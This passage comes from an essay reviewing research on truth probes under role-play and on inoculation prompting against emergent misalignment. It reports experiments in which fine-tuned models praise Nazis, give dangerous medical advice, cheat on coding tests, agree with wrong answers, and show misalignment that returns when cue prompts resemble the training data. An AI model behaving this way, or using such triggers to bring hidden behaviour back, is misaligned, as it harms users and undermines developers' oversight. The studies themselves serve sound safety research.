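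One of their probes for Llama-2-7B, trained without premises, gave answers an average probability of 50 per cent when no premise came first. The average rose to 78 per cent when a premise supported the answer and fell to 24 per cent when a premise contradicted it. But random characters in place of the premise changed the probability by about as much, on average, as the real premise had, and an unrelated sentence changed it nearly as much. When the researchers trained the probe with premises, nonsense and unrelated sentences still had a little over half the effect of real premises.

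Schouten and colleagues also labelled some premises "incorrect" to see whether the probe followed what the text asserted or the model's own assessment of the premise. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the version trained to follow instructions depended more on what the text asserted. They suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. If so, a chatbot that has defended a claim for several turns might start to represent it as true. They also steered Llama-2-13B's activations for true premises towards "false", which lowered the probability of the answers those premises supported by up to about ten percentage points. This suggests that the model uses this direction, at least to some extent, when it draws conclusions.

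These models are old, but *How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) found that in four newer models, context also changes the direction that separates true from false answers. The directions with and without context were almost perpendicular in early layers and grew more similar in the middle ones. Context that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the direction further than context that agreed with it. Role-play often contradicts what a model has learned, so a probe trained on plain statements may work less well on it.

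### Fifteen characters from the past

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether role-play shifts a truth probe's scores for false claims towards true. They used ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five invented types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, Claude wrote 120 false claims that the character would probably have believed and 120 on related topics that the character would have rejected. Since all the claims are false, a difference in probe scores between the two groups can't come from their truth.

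The researchers changed the models in five ways:

- a prompt that described the character;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, which never gave the name;
- fine-tuning on 300 answers in the character's voice;
- Open Character Training, which first trains the model towards answers that fit a written description of the character's voice and worldview, and then on the character's reflections about itself;
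- fine-tuning on bad medical advice, which produced emergent misalignment, meaning harmful behaviour on many other subjects too.

The misaligned models served as a comparison. They did not play historical characters, and the researchers tested them on other falsehoods, such as Holocaust denial.

The main model, Llama 3.3 70B, identified itself as the character every time with the prompt and 98 per cent of the time after ordinary persona fine-tuning. Even with all 32 biographical questions, it did so only half the time, and for obscure characters it sometimes never did. A small change in the truth reading after those questions is therefore weak evidence about role-play.

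To compare the methods, the researchers set the average score of false statements to 0 and that of true statements to 1. The table shows how far the false claims moved on this scale and the results of two tests of behaviour.

| Training | Movement towards true | Stood by claims when challenged | Reasoned from claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
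| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning changed what the model said much more than it changed the truth reading. It raised the average score of falsehoods that the characters believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. True claims that the characters also accepted averaged 0.86 after fine-tuning. The three methods ranked in the same order on Qwen 3 8B, a smaller model, where the scores moved by 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

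The 0.12 for Open Character Training isn't quite comparable with the other two figures. It measures the gap that opened between believed and rejected falsehoods, at an earlier layer. At the later layer used for emergent misalignment, the gap was 0.20, so the two methods may differ by less than they appear to in the table.

They also differ in subject. The 0.28 for emergent misalignment averages over denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible. Some of the praise, such as a claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, is partly a value judgement, so a higher score might reflect approval as well as belief. But the denials are factual claims, and their scores rose just as much. Scores for ordinary false facts changed by only 0.01, so the training hadn't simply stopped the probe from detecting falsehoods.

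The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between role-play and misalignment either. Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on about 7,000 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the same number as in the bad medical advice dataset. Her false beliefs moved by 0.17, while the atrocity claims moved by 0.44 in the matching comparison.

Role-play did have a smaller effect that depended on the claim. The prompt lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement, including simple truths, but it lowered them least for falsehoods the character believed. In the probe's original units, these fell by 0.91, compared with 1.88 for falsehoods the character would have rejected. The difference was in the same direction for all 15 characters. Biographical facts had a similar effect, but facts about other characters produced about three quarters of the gap (0.67, compared with 0.88 for a character's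 own facts). Much of the effect on Llama may therefore come from a generally historical setting, although on Qwen only the character's own facts produced a gap.

### What the character would endorse

If a model represented everything a character endorses as true, the same direction would serve for both. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this by training another probe to separate the falsehoods that a character believed from those the character rejected. It was 95 per cent accurate. They then compared its direction *e* with the truth direction *t* using cosine similarity:

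$$\cos(e, t) = \frac{e \cdot t}{|e|\,|t|}$$

The cosine between the two directions was −0.003, an angle of about 90.2 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite. Activations can therefore move a long way along the new direction with almost no change in the truth score. Two random directions in a space this large would also be almost perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02 in magnitude, so the result shows only that the two directions are unrelated.

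This result matters most for the copywriter's case because it suggests that a model could represent "this is what the casino would say" separately from "this is true". When she writes "Your lucky night starts here", the model could then represent the slogan as the casino's position rather than as a fact or her own opinion.

However, the new probe may not have learned to detect endorsement. The instructions for writing Darwin's false beliefs specified superseded theories and outdated medicine, while those for the claims he would have rejected specified things like made-up historical events. A probe could distinguish old theories from invented events without representing anything about Darwin. In a later check, the researchers call the direction "era-topic".

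A minimal pair would keep the claim the same and change the character. For example, "Light travels through the ether" fits Darwin, who died in 1882, but not Alan Turing, who studied mathematics in the 1930s, after physicists had dropped the idea. A probe that only detected old theories would score the claim the same for both men, while one that tracked what the character endorses should score it high for Darwin and low for Turing.

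### Challenging the character

A model that represents a claim as true should also act on it. In the first test of behaviour, the researchers had the model make a false claim and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the second, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

After persona fine-tuning, Llama stood by 65 per cent of the true claims that the character accepted, 14 per cent of the falsehoods that the character believed and under 1 per cent of the falsehoods that the character rejected. It often withdrew a claim while staying in character, so it hadn't simply stopped playing the role. Some of these withdrawals may have fitted the role, since the prompt described Darwin as modest and willing to admit uncertainty, and such a man might well defer to experts. But modesty doesn't explain why it defended true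 claims so much more often than false ones.

The probe's truth score for a claim was only weakly related to whether Llama defended it. Llama defended about 7 per cent of claims with a low score (one standard deviation below the average) and 27 per cent of those with a high score. The correlation was 0.21, so the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in what Llama defended.

How often a model defended false claims and how much its truth reading changed disagreed more after the deeper training. Open Character Training made the model defend falsehoods at least as often as emergent misalignment did, with a smaller change in the truth reading. The misaligned models also defended false claims on nearly every subject, including claims about ordinary facts, whose truth readings had hardly changed. A model that insists Paris is in Germany may be defending whatever it has just said.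 That isn't the whole explanation, because misaligned Llama defended 56 per cent of its falsehoods but only 35 per cent of true statements. Still, whether a model defends a claim is a poor measure of whether it represents the claim as true.

After Open Character Training, Llama also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. A newly trained probe gave lower scores to truths that people of the character's time rejected, but the original probe didn't confirm this.

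### A conversation that reversed the reading

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much larger changes in Gemma 3 27B. They asked yes-or-no questions, supplied each answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". For a set of questions *q*, they measured how clearly the probe separated right answers from wrong ones:

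$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\phi(q, \text{right answer}) - \phi(q, \text{wrong answer})\big]$$

Here φ is the probe's score. If a right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, the question adds 3 to the margin. If the scores are reversed, it subtracts 3. A negative margin means the probe rates the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones.

The researchers began with a control conversation in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for the opposite of every real answer, followed by two examples of reversed answers. A probe trained on ordinary questions reversed its readings in this setting, so it had evidently learned something about which answer was expected. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions, labeling answers by whether they were factually true, and used it for the main experiments.

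They then gave Gemma two conversations written elsewhere, as though it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras (supposed energy centres in the body) and eventually calls itself a god. By the end of each conversation, the margin for questions on its topic became negative, while the margin for general facts stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the percentage it got right.

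| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99 | 12 | 95 | 95 |
| Its consciousness | 86 | 46 | 36 | – |
| Chakras | 78 | – | – | 0 |

The chakras conversation is the clearer case, because people disagree about what an AI should say about its own consciousness. The reversal also didn't depend on someone else having written the conversation, since the results were similar when the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma directly.

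In another experiment, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious, and the reading moved back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. In the chakras conversation, the reading moved much of the way back after a single exchange in which the model criticised its earlier answers, though the margin stayed below zero. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings follow the role the model is playing at that moment and don't show a lasting change in what it knows.

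Stories changed the readings far less than the conversations did. When the user asked for a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun and the model wrote one, the readings for questions on that subject changed very little. A story about a language model that became conscious had a somewhat larger effect. In a story, the assistant is the author and its characters make the claims, whereas in the chakras conversation the assistant makes them in its own voice.

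The smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed a similar but weaker pattern, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Steering was also unreliable. Without earlier text, pushing the activations along a related direction made the model answer "yes" more often. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often, but this reversal didn't happen after the conversation about consciousness.

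### Do the studies conflict?

The two studies tested different things, so both results could be right. The persona prompt described Darwin and his time, but it didn't contain a long argument for the ether. In the chakras conversation, the model had repeatedly made the kind of claim the researchers then tested. Sturgeon and colleagues had their models make false claims in the tests of behaviour, but they didn't take the truth reading after a long defence of one. The results would conflict if a model playing Darwin argued for the ether through a whole conversation and the reading still didn't change.

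The topics differ too. Gemma got only 78 per cent of the chakra questions right before the conversation began, so it may have represented those facts less firmly than general ones. The measures also differ, since Lampinen's margin compares the right and wrong answers to one question, whereas Sturgeon's persona scores compare groups of separate claims.

Whether the claim is in the user's turn or the model's seems to matter less. The persona study put the claim in the user's turn, while the conversation study probed the model's answer. But when Sturgeon and colleagues repeated their scoring with the claim in the model's turn, their results didn't change significantly.

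A harder problem is that a probe may have learned something other than truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to show how this can happen. A model learns a secret value, 0 or 1, and is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so if a probe is trained only on those cases, we can't tell which of the two it has learned. Jayabahu calls this "perfect aliasing".

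On a version of Gemma 2 that always lied to rivals, such a probe failed almost completely. Given one case where the value was 1 and another where it was 0, it ranked them correctly only 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A probe trained on both allies and rivals ranked them correctly every time. So the information was still in the activations, and the first probe's low score didn't mean that the model had lost it. (The prompt states the secret value, so the second probe may only have been reading a stored copy.)

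The opposite-day training in Lampinen and colleagues' study works in the same way, because it separates the truth from the expected answer. But it leaves another possibility open. Suppose the question is whether a chakra can make someone immortal, and the right answer is no:

| Setting | True answer | Expected answer | What the speaker seems to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | No | No | No |
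| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Chakras conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

Someone playing opposite day knows the real answer and reverses it, so in both training settings the truth matches what the speaker seems to believe. The truth and the apparent belief differ only in the chakras conversation. A probe that had learned to detect the speaker's belief would reverse there, as this one did. Its output would also move back and forth when the model argued both sides, and it would change little after a story, because a storyteller doesn't claim that the story happened.

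If this is right, the probe may have measured something close to the speaker's stance, and the model may have represented the facts correctly. To check, researchers could train a new probe on examples that include people who are sincerely wrong, such as a flat-earther answering questions about geography, and label each answer by whether it is factually true. If the new probe rated the chakra claims as false throughout the conversation, the old one had probably been measuring the speaker's stance. If no such probe worked, it would be more likely that the role had changed how the model represented the facts, although a failed probe can't prove that information is missing.

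The persona study gives some evidence that its probe wasn't tracking expected answers. One would expect a model speaking as Darwin to accept the ether, but fine-tuning it to speak as him changed the probe's reading of such claims only slightly. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may instead track how coherent or likely a statement is. Coherence alone doesn't fit the conversation study well, since claims about people in the sun are coherent within a story about them, yet the probe's reading barely changed. But Schouten's results with random characters show that context can change a probe's reading for reasons unrelated to truth, coherence or anyone's beliefs.

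Researchers also have to decide whether to keep the original probe or train a new one after changing the model or its prompt. For one prompt in Jayabahu's game, a newly trained probe ranked only 8 per cent of pairs correctly with rivals, while a probe kept from another prompt ranked 98.6 per cent correctly. Both ranked every pair correctly with allies. The choice also affects the size of the Open Character Training result. A new probe gave the gap of 0.20, while the original gave 0.04, or 0.39 after the researchers reset the 0 and 1 on its scale for the trained model. For emergent misalignment, the original probe gave larger movements than the new one, so that result isn't caused by the choice of probe.

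### What experts believe and what the model believes

A model can also report what others think without playing a character. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing*, Liu and Ren (2026) tested whether models separate such reports from statements of their own position. They asked eight models about 104 subjects, ranging from textbook science to policy and taste. One version of each question asked what "mainstream academic or expert opinion" holds. Another addressed the model as "an agent with your own views and perspectives" and asked for its personal position.

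Two other language models labelled each sentence of the answers. The researchers counted only sentences on which both agreed, and calculated the share that expressed the speaker's own stance:

$$\text{stance density} = \frac{N_{\text{stance}}}{N_{\text{stance}} + N_{\text{report}}}$$

If none of the counted sentences in a model's answer about the experts express a stance, and three of the eight in its personal answer do, the density rises by 0.375. It rose for all eight models, by an average of 0.55 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.54 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 0.09 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

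A bigger rise isn't always better. Of the 104 questions, 24 had textbook answers, and a good assistant has no reason to switch from facts to opinions on those. A model that switched completely on the other 80 and not at all on these would score 80/104, or 0.77. Liu and Ren don't break the results down by subject, so Gemini may have scored low because it sensibly kept to facts on chemistry or because it avoided taking sides on policy.

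When asked the neutral question "what is your take?", most models used almost no phrases such as "I think", yet between 27 and 48 per cent of their counted sentences expressed a stance. Searching for "I think" would have missed most of these sentences. Asking a model to map the range of existing opinions reduced how often it expressed a stance, about as much as asking what experts think did.

The test has no human labels to check the two judges against, and it examines only the models' words. It also can't show that a "personal position" is any less of a role than Darwin's, because the prompt tells the model to answer as an agent with views. The experts and the model should usually agree on settled questions, so a question about the ether would better distinguish the model's view from the experts'. A model should say that light travels through the ether when asked what physicists believed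 in 1880, but that there is no ether when asked for its own view. If it is playing Darwin, it should answer both questions by saying that light travels through the ether.

What models say about themselves also depends on formatting. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight small chat models questions such as what it feels like to be them, with and without the chat template, the hidden markers that show where each turn begins. With the template, 53 per cent of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" and 1 per cent described feelings. Without it, 36 per cent contained a disclaimer and 15 per cent described feelings.

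Maczan then found a direction for these disclaimers in three of the models. Adding it raised the share of answers with a disclaimer from 54 to 77 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the share to 40. A random direction had little effect on two of the models but lowered the rate by 25 percentage points in the third, Qwen 2.5 7B, so the evidence for that model is weaker. Because the format partly produces the phrase, a chatbot's "I'm just an AI" is weak evidence about the model, just as the copywriter's "I don't gamble" is weak evidence about her when her agency requires her to say it.

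## Does stating a purpose in training examples change what a model learns from them?

Telling someone "I wrote it for work" changes how they interpret a piece of writing, and stating a purpose in a training example may similarly change what a model learns from it. Fine-tuning on an example makes a model more likely to produce similar answers, but if the example gives an innocent reason for a bad answer, the model might learn something different.

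### The same insecure code, with and without a reason

In the 2025 paper that introduced emergent misalignment, Jan Betley and colleagues compared training examples with and without a stated purpose. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on coding requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The model then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. On eight open questions, including one about how to make a quick buck, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

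In the control version, users asked for insecure code and said they needed it for teaching. Models trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, although they learned from the same kind of code.

In the control, the model is like the copywriter in that it writes for another person's purpose, so what it writes is poor evidence of its own values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 per cent of assistants are malicious. When nobody asks for a flaw, a malicious assistant adds one half the time and a helpful assistant adds one time in a thousand. A single flawed answer then raises the probability that the assistant is malicious from 1 to 83 per cent. If a teacher asks for the flaw, both kinds of assistant supply it equally often, so a flawed answer leaves the probability at 1 per cent.

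Fine-tuning doesn't literally perform this calculation. But if it refines one of the many characters a model can simulate, as Marks and colleagues argue, unexplained flaws should push that character towards malice more than requested flaws do.

In the control, users both asked for the flaws and gave an innocent reason for wanting them. Training on examples where users want insecure code to break into a neighbour's computer would help to separate the effects of the request and the reason. Stating the purpose also didn't stop the models from learning to write insecure code. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) report that models trained on the teaching examples wrote it about as often as those trained on the unexplained ones.

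### Asking for the bad behaviour

Tan and colleagues turned this effect into a technique, which a second group developed independently in the same month. To use inoculation prompting, a developer

1. writes an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour;
2. adds it to the training examples without changing the answers;
3. fine-tunes the model on them;
4. leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

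Tan and colleagues first tested a harmless case, in which they rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers also used Spanish and capitals when answering questions on other subjects. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but often still used capitals.

With the small model Qwen2.5-7B, 75 per cent of answers were then in capitalised English. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, 96 per cent were in ordinary Spanish. No training answer had either combination. But both figures come from a test prompt that ended with "Be concise", and without those words the first figure fell to 35 per cent.

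The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, answers that exploited a grading rule, and expressions of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the examples greatly reduced the misalignment in all three, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

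This complicates the comparison with the copywriter. The model was protected both by a stated teaching purpose, which implies that the assistant means no harm, and by "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which states the opposite. So the protection can work even when the assistant appears to endorse the harm. Both prompts make the bad answer less surprising. Tan and colleagues suggest that when a model is already likely to give an answer, training puts less pressure on it to change its general behaviour.

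Researchers could test whether a model treats a stated reason as evidence of its own stance by fine-tuning two copies on the same casino slogans, with different reasons in the requests. One copy would write them "for a client" and the other "because you love casinos". If the model does treat the reason as evidence of its stance, the second copy should become more favorable toward gambling than the first. If a reason only makes the slogans easier for the model to predict, both reasons should limit how much training increases the model's enthusiasm for gambling, and "because you love casinos" might limit it more.

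### How much carries over to ordinary use

The other paper, whose main title is also *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), tested four cases in which training examples taught a useful skill together with a bad habit. It also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the habit before training and how well the instruction worked in training. The last column gives the correlation between the two.

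| Training examples | Bad habit | Instruction added in training | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | Cheating on tests | Make the code work only for the given test | 0.57 |
| Restaurant reviews that score high whenever they mention ambience | Judging reviews by that mention | Reviews in the ambience category score higher | 0.90 |
| Maths questions in which the user's answer is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | Behave as if the user's answer is correct | 0.57 |
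| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Abuse | Write a very mean reply | 0.69 |

In every case, some instructions reduced the habit, usually with little loss of the skill. On the coding task, two of the four written instructions led a model trained only on cheating solutions to solve more problems properly than it had before training.

Wichers and colleagues also proposed a simple model of why this works. Let $T_0$ be how strongly the model shows a trait before training, without the instruction, and $T_s$ how strongly it shows the trait with the instruction. Let $T^*$ be the level of the trait in the training answers. They assume that training brings the model up to $T^*$ when the instruction is present, and that a fraction *k* of this change carries over to use without the instruction:

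$$T_{\text{after}} = T_0 + k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

Suppose a model normally scores 10 out of 100 for enthusiasm about gambling, and the casino slogans in its training data score 80. These numbers are invented too.

| Added instruction | $T_s$ | *k* | Enthusiasm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1 | 80 |
| "Write as the casino's copywriter" | 70 | 1 | 20 |
| "Venus spins clockwise" | 10 | 1 | 80 |
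| "Venus spins clockwise" | 10 | 0.2 | 24 |

The formula allows for two different explanations of inoculation. The meaning explanation (second row) is that the model understands the instruction and already produces most of the behaviour, so there is little left to learn. The fixed-prompt explanation (last row) is that the model ties what it learns to whatever text was always present in training, and shows less of it when that text is missing. In that row, a fact about Venus works almost as well as a relevant instruction.

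The explanations differ on how much the model keeps of the other things it learns from the examples. Suppose the slogans also teach the model to be concise, raising its concision score from 20 to 70. The copywriter instruction doesn't ask for concision, so if *k* is 1, the model keeps the full improvement. If *k* is 0.2, its score reaches only 30, because useful habits are also tied to the prompt.

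In a test on GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues found that *k* was close to 1 across 32 measurements and a little lower where the effects were large. When the training answers were playful and brief, a model trained with an instruction to be brief learned nearly all the playfulness and almost none of the brevity. When the answers were empathetic and playful, an instruction to be playful also stopped the model from learning empathy. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the instruction had already brought out some of the empathy that the researchers wanted the model to learn.

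### Evidence that the model uses the meaning

In both groups' experiments, irrelevant instructions mostly protected models less well than relevant ones, which is evidence that the protection doesn't come from just any fixed text. Tan and colleagues wrote a placebo instruction that closely resembled a working one but didn't mention errors in the code, and it failed to prevent misalignment. On the restaurant reviews, telling the model that reviews in the "shoe size" category scored higher worked much worse than naming ambience.

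Tan and colleagues also gave a phrase a meaning that no model could have picked up from ordinary text. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to speak German when told "You are Alice" and Spanish when told "You are Bob". They then trained it on German answers. If those examples began with "You are a helpful assistant", the model started to speak German as Bob too. If they began with "You are Alice", it still spoke Spanish as Bob. "You are Alice" had no such effect without the first round of training, so the difference must have come from what the model had learned about Alice. In a similar experiment with capitals, however, "You are Alice" worked less well than a plain instruction.

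If the meaning explanation is right, instructions that a model won't or can't follow should also fail to stop it from learning the behaviour in training. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Inoculation Adapters*, with one model that refused an instruction to produce hate speech and another that couldn't write in an unfamiliar cipher when instructed to. The researchers had more success when they replaced the instruction with a removable set of extra weights, already trained to produce the behaviour.

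One result doesn't fit the formula. The base version of Qwen 2 didn't cheat on the coding tests before training, whatever the instruction, so $T_s$ was no higher than $T_0$. The formula then predicts that instructions to cheat give no protection unless *k* is low, but they did protect the model, and much better than unrelated instructions did. The model may have learned to follow the instructions early in fine-tuning, in which case its responses before training are a poor measure of how the instructions affected it later.

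Small changes in wording can also have larger effects than the difference in meaning would suggest. "You are malicious" reduced the misalignment caused by insecure code to nearly zero, while "You are evil" had much less effect. On the maths task, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's answer was correct worked far better than one to "respond" as if it was. Malice suggests intent to harm more clearly than evil does, which may explain the first result, but it's harder to explain the second by a difference in meaning.

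In the clearest example, Tan and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to love owls and had it write about 30,000 lists of random numbers. A copy of the model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25 per cent of the time, up from 10 per cent. Telling the copy during training that it loved owls prevented the increase, but so did telling it that it hated owls. Telling it that it loved birds didn't prevent it. In this case the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude towards owls.

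### Evidence that any fixed prompt can work

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated seven experiments from the two groups and added irrelevant prompts, including the fact about Venus. In one experiment, they trained a model on answers that were French and playful. They wanted to keep the French, but a fixed instruction to be playful suppressed both traits. Irrelevant prompts also partly or fully suppressed some traits. When the researchers reworded the instruction thousands of times, the model kept most of its French and became only slightly more playful. This is good evidence that part of the original effect came from seeing exactly the same text in every example.

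In most of the other experiments, rewording brought back the unwanted trait as well as the wanted one. For insecure code, one irrelevant prompt considerably reduced emergent misalignment, and so did merely training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant."

In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant prompts helped the traits spread instead of suppressing them. Riché and Warncke conclude that the fixed prompt explains part of the effect in at least some cases, but they couldn't determine how much. They used weaker models than GPT-4.1 and ran each training condition once, so some of the differences between prompts may be due to chance.

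Models can learn to link bad behaviour to a context even when the training examples state no purpose. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When they changed a prompt from a user bored on a road trip to a user bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned.

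In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, with the code in a fifth of the examples. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4 per cent of standard questions, but to 22 per cent when it was told to format its answers as Python code. So a model that passes the standard tests can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training examples.

### When the behaviour comes back

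Dubiński and colleagues revisited Betley's control and found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples showed significant misalignment when the test questions contained cues from those examples. Tan and colleagues got a smaller effect by adding only "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity". The original model didn't misbehave with this prompt, so the prompt alone wasn't the cause. If the models had learned that insecure code was acceptable for teaching but otherwise wrong, a teaching context should have been safe. A defender of the meaning explanation could say that the model had learned to supply bad examples for classes and was now doing so too broadly, but the innocent purpose would still be triggering harmful behavior.

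Reassuring instructions can also bring misalignment back. After training on insecure code with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models gave some misaligned answers when told "You write secure code". This prompt contradicts what the models did in training, though it isn't the opposite of the training prompt, and it mentions code, which every training example contained. Dubiński and colleagues found more direct cases, in which prompts similar in form to the original instruction but opposite in meaning brought the misalignment back. The effect was weaker but still present when models trained on their own answers or on answers that included reasoning.

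A label with no prior meaning gives similar results. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), researchers taught a model an invented "quarantine" token and used it to mark risky advice in later training. Prompts that negated the quarantine instruction often still produced misaligned answers, though the effect's strength varied widely between training runs.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for what the effective triggers have in common. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of harmful advice, each time with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time on average without a system prompt, and 48.1 per cent with the original instruction. Many other prompts produced rates in between.

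The researchers compared each prompt with the training context in two ways. They compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the training examples, and they used a separate program to compare the prompt's wording and meaning with those of the training instruction. They then calculated how well each measure predicted the order of the prompts from weakest trigger to strongest, where a correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking. They did the same for models trained on foreign-language answers in capitals, with an instruction to capitalise.

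| Returning behaviour | Model | Similarity of activations | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | Qwen 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | Qwen 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The figures for capitals suggest that the models didn't simply react to familiar words. Some prompts told the model not to use capitals, in wording similar to the training instruction. The negative correlations would make sense if these prompts didn't usually bring capitals back. In that case, the models followed a negation that models in the other experiments often failed to follow.

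Kwon and colleagues caution that their results are correlational. They measured activations just before the answer, so the activations may partly reflect that the model is about to misbehave, whatever the reason. They also chose the layer with the highest correlation, which may make the measure look better than it is. Steering the model's activations would be a stronger test.

### Showing the model where the behaviour should stop

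In ordinary inoculation prompting, every training example includes an instruction to behave badly. No example shows how to answer without that instruction, so the training data leave open which other prompts the model should treat as similar. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation, in which a small set of examples shows the wanted behaviour without the unwanted one. These clean examples have varied prompts, including some that negate the instruction. The remaining examples keep the instruction.

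The clean examples made up 5 per cent of the data, but Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training. In all six experiments, when prompts didn't ask for the unwanted behaviour, the resulting models showed it less often than models trained with ordinary inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted behaviour. Repetition explains only part of this improvement, because the results were worse when the researchers used the same examples equally often but gave all of them the instruction. Models can therefore learn to treat an instruction and its negation differently, but they do so more reliably after training on examples of both.

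Users can still get the bad behaviour from an inoculated model by asking for it. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found that after stratified inoculation, typing the original instruction produced misaligned answers 12 to 32 per cent of the time in their main tests. They replaced the English instruction with a new token trained to stand for the bad behaviour, and removed the token before anyone used the model. Typing the English instruction then produced misaligned answers at most 8 per cent of the time. But the method failed to prevent sycophancy and abuse. An automated search for strange strings of text, which needs access to the model's weights, also brought back at least part of the bad behaviour in two of the three models. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

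Anthropic has used inoculation prompting beyond small experiments, in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. Riché and colleagues cite earlier work at Anthropic in which inoculation prompting reduced misalignment from cheating on tasks by 75 to 90 per cent. Developers can also try to repair the remaining triggers afterwards. Gautam and Shah report in *Sealing conditional misalignment in inoculation prompting* (2026) that further training for consistent answers reduces the misalignment.

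### Learning more from reliable sources

A label can affect how much a model learns from a text, as well as when the model shows a behaviour. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people made-up names and fine-tuned models on definitions of those names. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which showed whether the definition agreed with questions and answers elsewhere in the data.

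In a second round of training, the models saw new definitions, each beginning with one of the same two strings, but no questions about them. Afterwards they answered questions about the new names better if the definitions had begun with the reliable string. The models had evidently learned in the first round which string marked useful information, and then learned more from texts that began with it.

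The strings were random, so the models couldn't have learned what they meant from ordinary text. The test questions didn't contain the strings. This result differs from misalignment that returns when a user mentions fishing, because the models could use what they had learned without seeing the strings.

These models were small, and the first round gave them many examples of how reliable each string was. A single "for work" in a request provides no comparable evidence. A model could also learn how reliable a text is without learning whether its writer endorses it. If other texts often contradict advertisements, a model could learn to absorb less from a casino's slogans than from an encyclopedia. It would then be less likely to treat "Your lucky night starts here" as a fact, even without representing what the copywriter thinks of casinos.

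## Can a system represent or take a stance without human experience?

A critic could accept the results of every experiment on probes and fine-tuning and still deny that a model represents the copywriter's stance. A model has never gambled, lost its savings or felt awkward in front of a colleague, so the critic could argue that its activations can be about patterns of words but not about the copywriter's attitude to gambling. The critic could add that when a model writes "I think casinos do more harm than good", there is no one who holds that opinion.

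The first complaint is about whether a model can represent someone else's stance, and the second is about whether it can have one of its own. A biographer with no interest in roulette can represent a gambler's love of it in detail. Conversely, a newborn who spits out something bitter rejects it without representing anyone else's attitude.

### Can form alone carry meaning?

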